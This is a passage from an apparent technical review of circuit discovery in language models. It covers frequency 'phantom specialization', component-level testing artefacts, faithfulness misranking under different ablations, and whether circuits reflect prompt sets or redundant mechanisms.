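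Edges found only for rare words helped almost as much with common words, which suggests that they don't carry out a special computation for rare words. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. The edges found in only one condition were also unstable, with just 1% to 2% of them appearing in all three samples. In the four larger models, edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. This apparent adaptation to word frequency is called "phantom specialization".

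Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a control experiment to check that these tests could detect real specialization. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorized one. In six models, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and ablating MLP layers did the opposite. Circuits from repeated samples of the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although two cleanly separated mechanisms are probably easier to tell apart than the mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

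Whole circuits were less interchangeable than the added edges. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

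Their method also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together, so the test would miss a difference between two bands that used the same edge at different positions. Such differences matter for DoubleIO, where the same heads have to process a second name at another position.

#### Whole components can hide the difference

Many studies compare or test circuits by whole components. If a circuit contains even one outgoing edge from a head, such a test leaves all of that head's outgoing edges intact. Suppose one circuit contains only the edge from head X to head Y, and another only the edge from X to head Z. The circuits share no edges, but the test keeps all of X's outgoing edges in both cases, so both get the same score.

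The extra edges can also make an incomplete circuit look faithful. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions, both alone and with every other outgoing edge from the same components. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 0.12 with the common edges alone and about 0.97 with the extra edges. The increase was at least 0.22 in every model. Two circuits that both score close to 1 with the extra edges included may therefore agree mainly because of edges that neither discovery run selected.

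Testing by components is reasonable if the claim is only about which components matter. It doesn't support claims about how they are connected or whether the selected edges are sufficient.

### When faithfulness picks the worse circuit

Researchers who have several circuits for the same task normally choose the most faithful one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether this choice is sound by comparing circuits of equal size. It measures faithfulness by the KL divergence between circuit and model on 100 validation prompts, where lower is better. It then measures how often each circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts. For Greater-Than, it counts valid years instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the more faithful one does worse on the new prompts.

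Four discovery methods were run 30 times each on IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and a task in which GPT-2 small completes acronyms. One of the methods, Edge-SP, learns a mask over the edges. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for each type of ablation used to measure faithfulness. The figure in brackets is the average loss on the new prompts, in percentage points, for the misranked pairs only.

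| Discovery method | Values from other prompts | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The average loss of 11.75 points applies only to misranked pairs of Edge-SP circuits under zero ablation. The test on new prompts always used values from other prompts instead of zeros, so the two scores came from different ablations. Circuits often rank differently when the ablation changes, so some disagreement is expected. Edge-SP's circuits for acronyms were also often poor, matching the model's answers only 33% of the time on average, compared with 88% for the published circuit. When circuits differ this much in quality, choosing the wrong one probably loses more points.

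When both tests used values from other prompts, the average loss was between 0.87 and 1.96 points. With 100 test prompts, that is about one or two answers, so chance could explain some of these misrankings. A circuit that was at least 5 points worse scored better on all three metrics (KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference) in only 144 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits, counting each type of ablation separately.

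But the problem doesn't depend on the discovery methods. The researchers also made circuits by randomly replacing parts of the published ones while keeping their size fixed. When ablation used values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four tasks. With zero ablation on Greater-Than, it misranked 53.4%, no better than chance, with an average loss of 25.52 points.

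*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes these errors to ablation changing the inputs of the remaining components. A circuit can score well by tolerating the replacement values rather than by reproducing the model's behaviour better. To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both validation and new prompts. They restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits and recalculated the scores. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough in 60.

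The experiment shows that the ranking can depend on a few signals outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence about how often this causes misranking, because the researchers tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair and needed only one that worked on both sets of prompts. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself. Matching the model's answers on new prompts tests behaviour, so even the circuit that matches better may not be the model's actual mechanism.

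### Artefacts of the prompts or several descriptions?

One interpretation of this variation is that circuits are artefacts of the prompt set. A discovery method would then find whichever edges happen to reproduce the behaviour on the prompts supplied, and it would be an overclaim to call them the circuit for the task. If so, circuits should be less accurate on other prompts, and edges found on only one kind of prompt should help mainly on that kind.

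Another interpretation is that several different circuits can adequately describe the same mechanism. If a model has redundant paths, a search for a small circuit can keep one and drop another with little effect on the output. If so, circuits found on different sets of prompts should work on each other's prompts even when they share few edges. The edges they don't share should vary from sample to sample and help about equally on each set.

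The results for word frequency largely fit the second interpretation. Those for replacing names with letters fit the first better, because each circuit fell short on the other's prompts in all three models. The circuits still scored between 0.56 and 0.79 on those prompts, so they have a good deal in common. The many one-way transfers don't clearly favour either interpretation, since one circuit may include most of what another needs. The two studies also changed different things, and a model may handle rare and common words in the same way but treat "Person X" differently from "Mary".

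If so, the dependence on prompts would come from the model rather than the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* takes this position and suggests defining a task as the set of prompts for which the model uses the same circuit. But researchers would first need a way to decide when two circuits are the same, and the Pythia results show that edge overlap alone is not enough.

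A stronger test would be to find several circuits for each wording, each from a fresh sample of prompts, and evaluate every circuit on every wording with only its selected edges intact. If accuracy drops no more between wordings than between samples of one wording, the circuits are probably alternative descriptions of the same mechanism. A larger, repeatable drop would suggest different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* makes part of this comparison. Circuits from two halves of the same version had a Jaccard index of 0.58, while the seven pairs that failed in both directions had indices of 0.30 to 0.48. Sampling therefore accounts for much of the difference in edges between those versions, but probably not all of it.
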